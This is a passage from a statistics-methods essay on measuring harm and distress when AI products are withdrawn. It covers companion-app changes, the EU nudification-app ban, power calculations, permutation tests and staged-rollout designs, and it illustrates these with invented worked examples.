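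A minor product change is unlikely to have made suicidal users feel better. Complaints about the change may instead have lowered the share of posts that express suicidal thoughts by adding to the total. If 2 of every 100 posts express such thoughts and users add 20 complaints, the share falls from 2 to 1.7 per cent even though nobody feels any different. This could explain part of the 46 per cent fall. Researchers could check by also reporting the number of posts that express suicidal thoughts.

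Events without transition support, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model for a while, had a 49 per cent larger jump in the odds of loneliness (7 to 108). The difference then shrank by about 3.8 per cent a day, so it would have disappeared in 10 or 11 days. This is encouraging for developers who plan to offer support, although companies that offer it may also handle closures better in other ways, and 19 events are too few to separate four overlapping risk factors with much confidence.

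### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide, so no country could serve as a control group.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 users of Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 0.13 per cent (4 of 3,072) before 3 February to 0.65 per cent (63 of 9,721) from that date on. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

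The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in the same weeks of 2022, giving a difference-in-differences estimate of 12 points. Comparing the two years removes seasonal changes, but it assumes that the forums would otherwise have changed in the same way in both years. The mental health result has no comparison year and depends on only 67 posts.

On 24 March, Replika's owner let users who had joined before February restore the feature. The data stop at the end of February, so they can't show whether distress fell when the feature returned. A study that continued into April could check this.

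De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold and rejected them had an average mourning score of 51 out of 100, against 8 for those who imagined that it stayed the same. The score for a cold companion was 39 if the company let users go back to the old version. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but people may not know how they would feel after a real update. The companion in the scenario also stays and rejects its user, which could hurt more than if it disappeared.

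The studies of GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 describe users' reactions in more detail but are less useful for measuring an effect. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written over nine days by only 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts from the first 48 hours, mostly from X, and found attachment in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones.

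Neither study has data from before the removal or a sample of users who didn't mind it. Most people who use a hashtag asking a company to keep a model presumably object to losing it, so 27 per cent is a share of protest posts, not of ChatGPT users. The result also depends on the search terms and the definition of attachment, as the difference between the two figures for English posts, 27 and 38 per cent, shows. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some users of AI companions describe grief comparable to losing a person. Such accounts are good evidence that severe reactions happen, but not of how common they are.

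For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes both removals of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model without warning the first time and gave about two weeks' notice before retiring it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Comparing the two removals cannot cleanly show whether notice reduces distress, because from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. The users most attached to GPT-4o may therefore have lost part of what they valued months before February.

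According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release. An analyst who compared August 2025 with the average of the previous year would count some of that growth as a reaction to GPT-4o's removal.

### Can starting and losing a companion both raise distress?

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found signs that having an AI companion makes people less happy, even if losing one also makes them unhappy. They followed 1,984 Reddit users for a year before and a year after each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum. They matched these users to three comparison groups with similar posting habits, vocabulary and earlier expressions of distress, then estimated the difference-in-differences in percentage points of posts.

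| Expression | Against users of chatbots such as ChatGPT | Against users of voice assistants | Against other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

Replika users also wrote more about other people, which Yuan and colleagues regard as a possible benefit.

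The main weakness is that people choose when to start using Replika. Suppose 2 per cent of someone's posts express depression for eleven months. After a break-up, the share rises to 6 per cent for a month, and the person then downloads Replika. The share averages 4 per cent over the next year, compared with 2.3 per cent over the year before, so starting Replika appears to add 1.7 points even if the app did nothing. That is as large as most of the estimates in the table. Matching on yearly averages does not solve this, because the matched comparison group had no break-up.

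The removal of erotic role-play may also have affected these estimates. Yuan and colleagues found their Replika users through forum posts written from January 2023 onwards, one month before the removal. Some people may have posted for the first time because they were upset about the removal, so their recorded start date would mark the loss of a feature, not the start of their use. For anyone who started during the year before the removal, the year after they started includes the removal. Repeating the analysis without these two groups would show how much of the increase comes from the removal rather than from starting to use Replika.

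Still, starting to use an app and losing it can both raise distress. In the companion app example, users would have had 42 episodes a week per 1,000 people if the app had never existed, 50 with the app, and 57 just after the ban. Starting to use the app adds 8 episodes, and losing it adds another 7. This could happen if a companion gradually replaces friends, who don't return immediately when the app is gone. One of the 18 people Yuan and colleagues interviewed said that Replika had removed the need for a circle of friends.

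The other possibility is that companions help most people, and the increases that Yuan and colleagues found come from the troubles that led people to download one. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companions reduced loneliness. If companions do help, losing one would raise distress. Data from the weeks just after a withdrawal can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict a rise. Once people have adjusted, distress should settle below its earlier level if the app was harmful, and above it if the app was helping and users found no replacement.

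The 14-day window that Do and colleagues used is too short. In the example, it would capture the 12 episodes caused by the loss but not the later improvement. A study of teenagers who lost Character.AI would probably need to follow them for at least a school year, since new friendships and better sleep take time.

### Who posts, and who reports?

A withdrawal may change who posts. Posts in the Replika forums rose from 93 to 374 a day. Suppose the regular users still wrote 93 posts a day, 0.13 per cent of which mentioned mental-health problems. If 0.82 per cent of the other 281 posts mentioned such problems, the overall share would rise to 0.65 per cent. Those posts could come from people who had been struggling for months but had no reason to post until the feature disappeared.

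Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a fixed group of accounts before news of the withdrawal breaks and following only those. But some of those people will stop posting, and their silence is hard to interpret. Do and colleagues estimate that stress fell by about 0.4 per cent a day relative to its earlier trend, enough to cancel the initial rise in about two weeks, although the uncertainty interval includes zero. Users may have been recovering, or the most upset may have left for another product's forum, where their distress would continue but not appear in the data.

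Software that classifies posts can also respond to a change of subject. After a shutdown, users write that their companion has "died" or that they need to say goodbye, and a classifier trained on posts about suicide may flag those posts because of their wording. Moderators of Replika forums posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines, which could have prompted more discussion of suicide. When De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned a struggle with mental health.

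Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when the thing it looks for is rare. The classifiers that Do and colleagues used were about 90 per cent accurate in earlier tests. Suppose 1 per cent of posts are truly suicidal and a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time for both suicidal and other posts. It would flag 10.8 per cent of posts, and more than nine in ten of those would be false alarms. If the true share doubled to 2 per cent, the flagged share would rise only to 11.6 per cent. It would rise slightly more, to 11.8 per cent, if the true share stayed the same but a change in what people posted about raised false alarms by a tenth. Researchers should therefore have people read a random sample of posts from before and after the withdrawal, without telling them which period each post comes from.

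Reports of abuse have a similar weakness, because publicity about a ban can encourage victims to come forward. Suppose victims in North reported 40 per cent of abusive images before the ban and 50 per cent after it. The 50 weekly reports before the ban would represent 125 images, and the 38 afterwards would represent 76. Images would have fallen by 39 per cent, but reports by only 24 per cent. Reports can also fall by more than the abuse does. If victims reported images with a button inside the tool, switching off the tool would also remove the button.

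The choice of events matters as much as the choice of people, because Do and colleagues' list leaves out most changes that caused no protest. Suppose developers make 20 changes, and 4 raise distress by 15 per cent while the other 16 have no effect. If only those 4 cause protests, the average effect of the listed changes is 15 per cent, but the average across all 20 is 3 per cent. The list includes complete losses of access whether or not users protested, so a separate estimate for them would be more trustworthy. For other changes, researchers could start from developers' release notes, which also include updates nobody complained about.

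### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps may offer a better opportunity to measure a reduction in harm. These apps use AI to make nude images of real people from ordinary photographs. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026), and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Few people would count a user's disappointment at losing such an app as a harm, so the loss itself should matter much less than it does with AI companions. It will be harder to determine how much of the abuse moves to other tools.

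Counting closed apps would not answer that question. Researchers would need several outcomes, because each can mislead in a different way.

| Outcome | What it would measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and payments to nudification services from the EU | Whether people lost access | VPN users appear to be elsewhere |
| Anonymous surveys asking whether anyone made such an image of the respondent in the past three months | Harm from any tool | Victims may not know about an image |
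| New images that hotlines and platforms find, by date of creation | Images still being made | More searching finds more images |
| Reports to police and helplines | Victims seeking help | Publicity raises reporting |

Repeated surveys are probably the best source for the main outcome. They cover images made with general-purpose editors, messaging bots or models running on someone's own computer, and publicity should affect them less than it affects police reports. Researchers should count victims by where they live, since someone outside the EU can still make an image of a person inside it. The surveys need large samples because few people will have been victims in any three-month period.

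The ban covers the whole EU, so the comparison has to come from outside it. Nearby countries are the obvious candidates if they had similar rates of abuse before the ban and did not introduce their own restrictions at about the same time. But if app developers close their services everywhere, as Replika did with erotic role-play, abuse will also fall in the comparison countries, and the estimated effect will be too small. In that case, researchers can use traffic data from before the ban to compare EU regions where people used these apps heavily with regions where they used them little.

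Researchers should not use the autumn of 2026 as the "before" period, because developers and users could already have been reacting to the coming ban. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the amendment containing the ban had become law on 27 July, more than four months before the ban applied. A baseline from the year before July 2026 would be safer if lawmakers' earlier negotiations had not already affected use. It would also let researchers compare the same months of different years, which matters because abuse among pupils may fall during school holidays.

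If visits fall but surveys find as many new victims as expected from the trend in the comparison countries, the most likely explanation is that people moved to other tools. If surveys find fewer victims while police reports rise, the ban has probably reduced abuse and encouraged more victims to seek help. Data from the first few weeks will be of little use for either conclusion, because a January survey asking about the past three months would still include October and November.

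## How small an effect the study can detect

A study can miss a real effect if the outcome normally varies by more than the withdrawal changed it. The standard error should reflect that variation, but the usual estimate is often too small when only one country lost the product.

### Thousands of users, one country

Suppose an analyst follows 20,000 people in North and 20,000 in South, and a network failure keeps much of North offline for part of the ban. The estimate then has three parts:

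estimate = effect of the ban + (North's shock − South's shock) + sampling error

A shock here is anything other than the ban that moves a whole region's outcome. Sampling error comes from following some users instead of all of them, and following ten times as many would cut it by about two-thirds. It would not reduce the error from the network failure, which affected everyone in North. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Inference with few treated units* that data on individuals can give an accurate confidence interval for the sum of the effect and the shocks, but that this sum has no clear causal meaning.

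Bonabi and colleagues clustered their standard errors by user, which accounts for the similarity between one developer's weeks. Without this, 16 weeks from the same person would count as 16 independent pieces of evidence. But clustering by user treats two Italian developers as independent, even when the same event affects both.

Their 6.4 per cent fall in coding has a z-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of about −3. If the gap between Italy and the comparison countries also shifts by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent over a period like this, the z-value shrinks to −1.96, the edge of significance at the 5 per cent level. A shift of that size is plausible, because in the weekly estimates Italian output relative to the comparison group was about 5 per cent lower in the last four weeks before the ban than in the previous four. Sampling error probably explains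 part of that difference.

Standard errors clustered by country understate the uncertainty when only one country lost the product. The regression chooses β to fit that country's change exactly, so no unexplained change is left to show how much its outcome varies. The formula therefore treats that country's uncertainty as zero. Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, simulated studies of 100 groups. With one treated group, a clustered test designed to reject the true effect 5 per cent of the time rejected it 84 per cent of the time. The error rate was 36 per cent with two treated groups and 10 per cent with ten.

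### Using the regions that kept the product

Conley and Taber's alternative uses the comparison regions to find out how much the outcome changes by chance. For a ban in one region, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Estimate the effect in the usual way.
2. For each comparison region, calculate how far its change over the same dates differed from the average change in the comparison group.
3. Check whether the estimate is unusually large beside these differences.

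Alvarez and colleagues recommend a slightly modified version that is identical to a permutation test, with a pretend effect for each region that kept the product:

p = (1 + number of comparison regions with a pretend effect at least as large) / (1 + number of comparison regions)

Suppose 19 regions kept the image tool and none has a pretend effect as large as North's −16. The p-value is then 1/20, or 0.05, the smallest this test can give with 19 comparison regions. An effect of −50 would give the same p-value. If one comparison region had a larger pretend effect than North's, the p-value would be 0.10. With only South, East and West for comparison, it could never be below 0.25.

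Bonabi and colleagues had two comparison countries, so the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/3. A new study of the Italian ban could use all 26 other members of the European Union, which would lower the minimum to 1/27, or 0.037.

Allowing for chance changes in a whole region can make a confidence interval much wider. Conley and Taber studied a scholarship that the US state of Georgia introduced in 1993, using data on 34,902 young people in Georgia and 41 comparison areas. They estimated that it raised college attendance by 7.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5.8 to 9.7 points with clustering by state, but −1 to 21 points with their method. When they included nine more states that had introduced similar scholarships, the estimate fell to 5.1 points and their interval narrowed to 1.2 to 9.3, which excludes zero. Adding treated states narrowed the interval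 far more than adding students in Georgia would have.

The method assumes that chance changes are about as large in the treated region as in the others. This is doubtful when regions differ greatly in size. Malta has few software developers, so its coding output probably fluctuates more than Italy's. If an analyst compared Italy with many countries like Malta, their fluctuations could hide a real effect. If Malta had the ban and the comparison countries were larger, an ordinary fluctuation in Malta could be mistaken for an effect. With many comparison regions, the analyst can estimate how fluctuations depend on population and adjust for it.

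Even when the assumption holds, the test often misses real effects. In Conley and Taber's simulations, it detected a real effect in 14 per cent of trials with one treated group and in 54 per cent with five. A second banned region lowers the minimum p-value sharply, since there are 190 ways to choose two regions out of 20. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) adapts the test to regions that lose a product on different dates and shows how to draw a confidence band that covers all the points of an event study at once.

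Analysts with few regions but a long history can instead compare the gap during the ban with the gap in earlier periods. Two years of abuse reports would give 26 four-week blocks, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/27. This comparison assumes that the gap fluctuated in the same way throughout those two years, which is hard to believe if use of the tool was growing quickly. When several methods rest on believable assumptions, Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the results of all of them. The largest p-value is a cautious choice.

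### Would a study of North's ban find anything?

An analyst can calculate in advance how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size. This probability is the study's power. Suppose North and South have 2 million residents each. One week on each side of the ban then gives 100 and 76 reports in North, and 80 and 88 in South. On the ratio scale, the effect is:

log effect = ln(76/100) − ln(88/80) = −0.37

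This is the same 31 per cent reduction as before. If reports arrive independently of each other, the standard error depends only on the four counts:

standard error = √(1/100 + 1/76 + 1/80 + 1/88) = 0.22

Four weeks on each side would multiply every count by four and halve the standard error.

| Weeks on each side | Standard error | z-value | 95 per cent interval for the change in reports | Power if the true fall is 31% |
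|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | −1.7 | −55% to +6% | About 40% |
| 4 | 0.11 | −3.4 | −44% to −15% | About 93% |

A study with one week on each side would therefore probably miss the effect. If it did find a significant fall, it would exaggerate the effect, because with a standard error of 0.22 a fall has to be at least 35 per cent to be significant, and the true fall is 31 per cent.

These figures overstate the study's precision because abuse reports are rarely independent. If every victim reported four images at once, 100 reports would come from only 25 separate events. The standard error would double, and the z-value for the four-week study would go back to −1.7.

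Shocks to a whole region add uncertainty. Suppose reports are independent, but the gap between North and South also shifts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 15 per cent from one four-week period to the next. The z-value for the four-week study then shrinks from −3.4 to −2.0. With ten times as many residents in each region, it would still be only −2.4, and no number of residents could move it further from zero than −2.5. A longer study would help if the shocks were brief and tended to cancel out.

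### Deaths and other rare harms

The gravest harms are usually the rarest, so most withdrawals provide too few cases to study them. Suppose North and South each have 4 deaths a month of a kind the product might contribute to, and that the ban halves the number in North. One month on each side gives counts of 4 and 2 in North and 4 and 4 in South:

log effect = ln(2/4) − ln(4/4) = −0.69

standard error = √(1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 1.12

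The z-value is −0.6, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a 94 per cent fall to a more than fourfold rise. The formula is unreliable for counts this small, but an exact calculation shows that even if deaths in North stopped completely while South still had 4, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the ban 14 per cent of the time.

The study would need about 20 months of data on each side of the ban to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving in deaths. Detecting a 10 per cent fall, which is more realistic if most of the deaths have nothing to do with the product, would take about 60 years on each side. In two countries of 60 million people with the same death rates, it would take two years on each side. But over two years, other events, such as a new crisis service or a recession, could also change deaths in one country by 10 per cent.

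A study that finds no significant change in deaths after a withdrawal as short as Italy's provides almost no evidence that the product was safe. Its authors should report the confidence interval to show how large a harm remains possible. Researchers could use a more common outcome, such as calls to crisis lines, but they would have to assume that it rises and falls with deaths. Combining data from bans in several countries is better where possible, since it adds cases and lets unrelated national shocks cancel out.

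### Many studies of one ban

Large withdrawals are rare, so many teams may study the same one. If they tested 20 independent outcomes and the withdrawal affected none of them, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level. Journals would also be more likely to publish that false positive than the null results.

A team that tests all 20 outcomes can correct for the number of tests by requiring a p-value of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 for each. A permutation test with one treated region would need at least 399 comparison regions to reach that p-value, so 19 are too few. Separate teams can't easily make this correction because they don't know how many outcomes the others tested but never published.

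Several studies of one ban can also agree because they share the same error. If many Italians took a long weekend during the ban, the amount of coding and the number of analysts' forecasts might both have fallen. Two papers reporting these falls would look like independent evidence that ChatGPT mattered, even if the long weekend caused both.

One team's results can also undermine another's explanation. Suppose a researcher uses the Italian ban to estimate how developers' output affects investment in start-ups. The estimate is valid only if the ban affected investment solely through output. Evidence that the ban also made investors fear future regulation would contradict that assumption, even if the researcher had measured the lost output perfectly. Each new effect that researchers find makes it harder to attribute other outcomes to a single cause.

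Finance researchers have reused events in this way for decades. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026) examined 324 papers that reused 13 natural experiments, such as a US trial of looser rules on short selling. A multiverse analysis re-estimates a claim under every combination of defensible choices about the data and method. AI agents rebuilt each paper's data where necessary, tried to reproduce its main estimate, and then listed its analysis choices. The median paper had 26 such choices. Before any agent had seen the alternative results, another agent rejected invalid options and combined the rest for the four to eight most important choices. These combinations produced 62,409 estimates.

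| Result for claims of a positive or negative effect | Share |
|---|---|
| Main estimates that the agents reproduced | 42% |
| Alternative estimates with the published sign, average per claim | 68% |
| Alternative estimates with the published sign and p below 0.10, average per claim | 25% |
| Claims for which no alternative estimate met both conditions | 23% |

A true effect can lose significance when an analyst chooses a noisier measure, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the claims are false. Of all estimates, 43 per cent had the published sign but a p-value of 0.10 or more. The agents also had to rebuild most of the data. In 87 per cent of the failed reproductions where they could compare sample sizes, their sample size differed from the published one by more than 1 per cent. When they found the authors' own data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18 estimates. Still, a single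 choice could decide the result for 16 per cent of claims, so researchers have good reason to choose their outcome and method before seeing the data.

Claims about the most heavily reused experiments were no less robust on average than claims about other experiments. Among papers on the same experiment, however, later ones did slightly worse. For every ten earlier papers, the share of estimates with the same sign as the published result was 2.4 percentage points lower. The share that was also statistically significant was 1.6 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

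How directly the event affected the outcome seemed to matter more. For outcomes that the event changed directly, an average of 65 per cent of the alternative estimates supported the claim, compared with 26 per cent for outcomes one step further away and 22 per cent for those beyond that. Only eight claims concerned direct outcomes, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the difference is a reason to trust a study of what people did without ChatGPT more than a study of share prices, which the ban could affect only through many more steps.

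## Planning a staged withdrawal

Much of the uncertainty in studies of Italy's ban arises because only one country lost access. A company or regulator that has already decided to withdraw a product can reduce this problem by withdrawing it in stages, choosing when each group, region or channel loses access. People who still have the product form the comparison group for people who have just lost it.

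Suppose South's regulator follows North's and decides to remove the image tool. South has 2 million residents in 60 districts, and the company can switch the tool off one district at a time. The regulator wants to finish the removal within about three months and learn what it achieves.

### Choosing the units

The company could switch the tool off for randomly chosen users, for whole districts, or for everyone in some weeks and not in others.

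| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Some users lose the tool | Small effects on users' own work and habits | Effects on victims and on other users |
| Some districts lose the tool | The net effect on a place, including people who never used the tool | Small effects, because there are few districts |
| The tool goes off and on | Quick effects, even in a single region | Slow effects, such as grief, lost skills or new habits |

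A user-level study is precise because it has thousands of separate units. But most victims of abusive images are not users of the tool, so they belong to neither the treatment group nor the control group. Users who lose the tool can also ask a friend who still has it to make an image for them.

An on-off design can miss an effect entirely when the outcome responds late. Suppose the images people make in a week lead to 50 reports if the tool is on and 34 if it is off, and victims send half of those reports in the same week and half in the next. If the tool is turned off every other week, each week has 25 + 17 = 42 reports, so the estimated effect is zero instead of −16. Using four-week spells and dropping the first week of each from the analysis would solve this. But researchers can't learn what people do once they stop expecting the product back if it keeps returning, and repeatedly taking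 away an AI companion would be cruel.

Districts are the best choice for abuse reports if most of the harm stays inside them. Suppose 70 per cent of the images that harm a district's residents come from users in that district, and the rest come from users spread evenly across South. Removing the tool everywhere would cut reports by 16 per million, of which 11.2 depend on local users and 4.8 on users elsewhere. When half the districts have lost the tool, reports fall by 11.2 + 2.4 = 13.6 in those districts and by 2.4 in the others. The study would find an effect of −11.2 instead of −16.

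The regulator could merge the districts into 12 regions. If 90 per cent of the harm stayed inside a region, the estimate would be −14.4, but less precise. Roth and colleagues recommend clustering standard errors at the level at which treatment is independently assigned. If the regulator draws lots for 12 regions, the study therefore has 12 units, however many people live in them.

### Measuring spillovers by varying the share

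Researchers can also measure spillovers directly by varying the share of users who lose the tool across regions. In this invented example, the regulator randomly assigns each region to have the tool withdrawn from none, half or all of its users. Where half will lose it, the company then chooses those users at random. The outcome is the number of abusive images that accounts post each week per 1,000 users, whichever tool made them.

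| Share of users who lose the tool | Users who keep it | Users who lose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | |
| Half | 12 | 7 |
| All | | 4 |

Taking the tool from half the users in a region reduced abuse by only 0.5, to an average of 9.5, while taking it from everyone reduced abuse by 6. Comparing users within the half-and-half regions gives 7 − 12 = −5, which makes the partial withdrawal look much more successful than it was. Users who kept the tool posted 2 more images than users in regions where nobody lost it, perhaps because people asked them for favours.

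A company that ran only the user-level test would happen to estimate the effect of full withdrawal reasonably well, but would estimate the effect of partial withdrawal very poorly. Adding regions where 25 or 75 per cent of users lose the tool would show how the effect changes with the share of users who lose it, but each added share leaves fewer regions for testing the others.

### Drawing lots for the order

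Drawing lots to decide which districts go first avoids the bias of starting with those that have the most reports. Some of those districts will just have had a bad month, so their reports would fall anyway. Drawing lots also makes the choice between differences and ratios much less important, since the groups should have similar levels as well as similar trends. To limit chance differences, the regulator can sort the 60 districts into 20 sets of three with similar populations and past reports, then draw lots within each set.

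Random order also allows a more precise estimate, as Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show. With two groups, their estimator is:

estimate = gap between the groups after − b × gap between the groups before

Ordinary difference-in-differences subtracts the whole earlier gap between the groups from the later gap. If the order of withdrawal is random, the earlier gap is zero on average, so subtracting any fixed multiple of it gives the right answer on average, and the analyst can choose the multiple that gives the most precise estimate. Suppose outcomes vary equally before and after, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two periods. Subtracting the whole earlier gap is then no more precise than ignoring it, while subtracting half of it makes the standard error 13 per cent smaller than either.

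The gain can be much larger with many dates. Roth and Sant'Anna re-examined a training programme given to Chicago police officers in random order and found no significant effect on complaints against them. With an estimator that subtracts the whole earlier gap, they could not rule out a 33 per cent fall in complaints, but with their own they could rule out any fall larger than 13 per cent. Across the outcomes they studied, their estimator's standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller.

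Drawing lots for the order of withdrawal also allows a permutation test that doesn't depend on assumptions about how regions fluctuate. If six regions lose the product two at a time, there are 90 possible orders, so the p-value can be as low as 1/90. With a ban in only one of 20 regions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20.

Even without random assignment, the withdrawal dates may be close to random when the choice of places is not. Roth and Sant'Anna cite a study of US social security offices in which several factors predicted whether an office would close, but none consistently predicted when. An analyst who finds the same pattern in an AI withdrawal could limit the comparison to places that eventually lost the product.

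The organiser must also decide how many districts to include at each date. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2019) derives the most precise plan under a simple model. If the treatment affects only the period in which it happens, the treated share should rise in equal steps, for example 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent over five periods. If its effects last longer, the share should be smaller at first and larger at the end. Losing a tool usually has lasting effects, so the most precise plan would start slowly. But this calculation doesn't account for the harm that continues in districts still using the tool.

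### When dates differ and effects grow

Suppose the regulator divides the districts into three equal groups. The Early group loses the tool before the second four-week block, the Middle group loses it before the third, and the Late group keeps it throughout. Without the withdrawal, reports would rise by 2 per block in every group. Losing the tool reduces a group's reports by 4 in its first block without the tool, when many victims are still reporting older images, and by 16 in its second.

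| Weekly reports per million | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 46 | 44 | 34 |
| Middle | 44 | 46 | 44 |
| Late | 42 | 44 | 46 |

The true effects are −4 and −16 for Early and −4 for Middle, an average of −8. The ordinary regression, with a fixed effect for each group and block, gives −4. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) explains the discrepancy by showing that the regression estimate is a weighted average of every comparison between two groups, including comparisons with a group that has already lost the tool.

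| Comparison | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Early with Late | −10 | 1/3 |
| Middle with Late | −4 | 1/3 |
| Early with Middle, while Middle has the tool | −4 | 1/6 |
| Middle with Early, after Early has lost the tool | +8 | 1/6 |

The last comparison causes the error. Between blocks 2 and 3, reports fell by 2 in Middle and by 10 in Early, where the effect was still growing. Using Early as the comparison group makes it look as though losing the tool raised reports in Middle by 8. In the weighted average, this exactly cancels Early's effect of −16 in block 3. If Late had fewer districts than Middle, that effect would get a negative weight.

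Without Late, the regression would average only the last two comparisons and give +2. The regulator would conclude that removing the tool had increased abuse, although the removal had reduced abuse in every group and block that lost the tool. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) gives a similar example, in which true effects of 1, 1 and 4 produce an estimate of −1/2. It also reports that 40 per cent of the weights were negative in data from a published study of newspapers and voting. Hull's survey of economics papers suggests that a significant estimate with the wrong sign is rare in practice, but an organiser who controls the dates has no reason to take the risk.

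Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group in each period:

effect on group g in block t = change in g since its last block with the tool − change over the same blocks in groups that still have the tool in block t

In block 2, the comparison group for Early is Middle and Late, and the effect is (44 − 46) − 2 = −4. In block 3, only Late still has the tool, so it is the comparison group for both Early and Middle. The effect is (34 − 46) − (46 − 42) = −16 for Early and (44 − 46) − (46 − 44) = −4 for Middle. The analyst then chooses how to average the three effects. A simple average gives −8. Averaging by time since the loss gives −4 for the first block without the tool and −16 for the second, which is more useful to a regulator.

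If the late group had also lost the tool before block 3, that block would have had no comparison group, and the study would have ended with an estimate of −4. The regulator should therefore let the late group keep the tool until the effect has had time to develop.

### What to record, and how to restore access

Before the first switch-off, the regulator should publish its main outcome, the dates the analysis will cover and the smallest effect the study could detect. For South, the outcome might be reports of newly made images over the eight weeks after Early's switch-off date. The company should also keep a permanent record of which districts had the tool on each day.

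To find out which tools users switched to, researchers can survey a small sample in all 60 districts every few weeks about the image tools they used. The survey needs to include districts that still have the tool because use of rival editors may be growing everywhere. The company can add weekly usage totals from its other products. With these data, researchers could tell whether a small effect means that the tool was doing little harm or that its users switched to another one.

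People who close their accounts are hard to reach later, so the company should ask beforehand for permission to contact them. Suppose 1,000 people lose a companion app. Of the 800 who answer a survey a month later, 6 per cent report severe distress. Researchers then telephone a random 50 of the 200 who did not reply and reach all of them, and 14 per cent of them report severe distress. The best estimate for all 1,000 is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 14 = 7.6 per cent. The 50 calls improve the estimate more than another few hundred replies from people who were easy to reach would.

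Restoring the product to groups of users in random order creates a second experiment, in which people still waiting are the comparison group. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to everyone at once and with a new filter, which ruled this out. A company planning this second experiment should restore the version it withdrew, at least until the last group has it.

Analysts should also change their method at that point, because Callaway and Sant'Anna assume that a unit stays treated once its treatment begins. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects (2020)* presents estimators that allow treatment to fall as well as rise, and allow past treatment to still affect the outcome. These estimators suit a restored tool because people who spent two months without it may have changed their habits.

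### Change.org's late launch in Australia

Corpus and colleagues' study of Change.org shows that a company can reveal a lot about a tool's effects by releasing it in different countries on different dates, even without planning an experiment. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access to the AI writing tool from 2 October 2023, and Australia got it in late December. Corpus and colleagues compared 42,111 petitions from the eleven weeks in between with 237,020 from the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool.

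Access made the median petition 53.6 words (49 per cent) longer and made petitions more similar to each other. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to be better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of −6.4 to +1.3. Corpus and colleagues had registered that share as their main outcome in advance. A team that chose its main outcome after seeing the results could have presented the longer, better-rated petitions as a success.

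The result for comments depends heavily on Australia, the only comparison country in the main analysis. Australia held a national referendum on an Indigenous advisory body on 14 October 2023, which may have changed what people petitioned about and how readily others responded. Clustering standard errors by month, as Corpus and colleagues did, doesn't account for a shock that affects one country for the whole eleven weeks. They did get similar results from a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India, although petitions in those two countries had followed different trends before the launch. With four countries, a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/4.

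The evidence for the increase in length is much stronger. The increase appeared in every week after the full launch. Among people who wrote one petition before they had access and another afterwards, the second was 39 per cent longer, compared with only 6 per cent among those who had no access for either petition.

Corpus and colleagues had to leave out the 26-week trial, during which Change.org was still changing the instructions it gave the model. With a record of who had access to which version, those weeks could have been the strongest part of the evidence.

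Unlike people affected by a withdrawal, nobody in Australia had got used to the tool and then lost it. Removing it now might not shorten petitions by 53.6 words, because writers could paste in text from another chatbot or might have learned to write longer petitions themselves. Its removal might also discourage people who had only written petitions with the tool.

### Bans on AI answers at Stack Exchange

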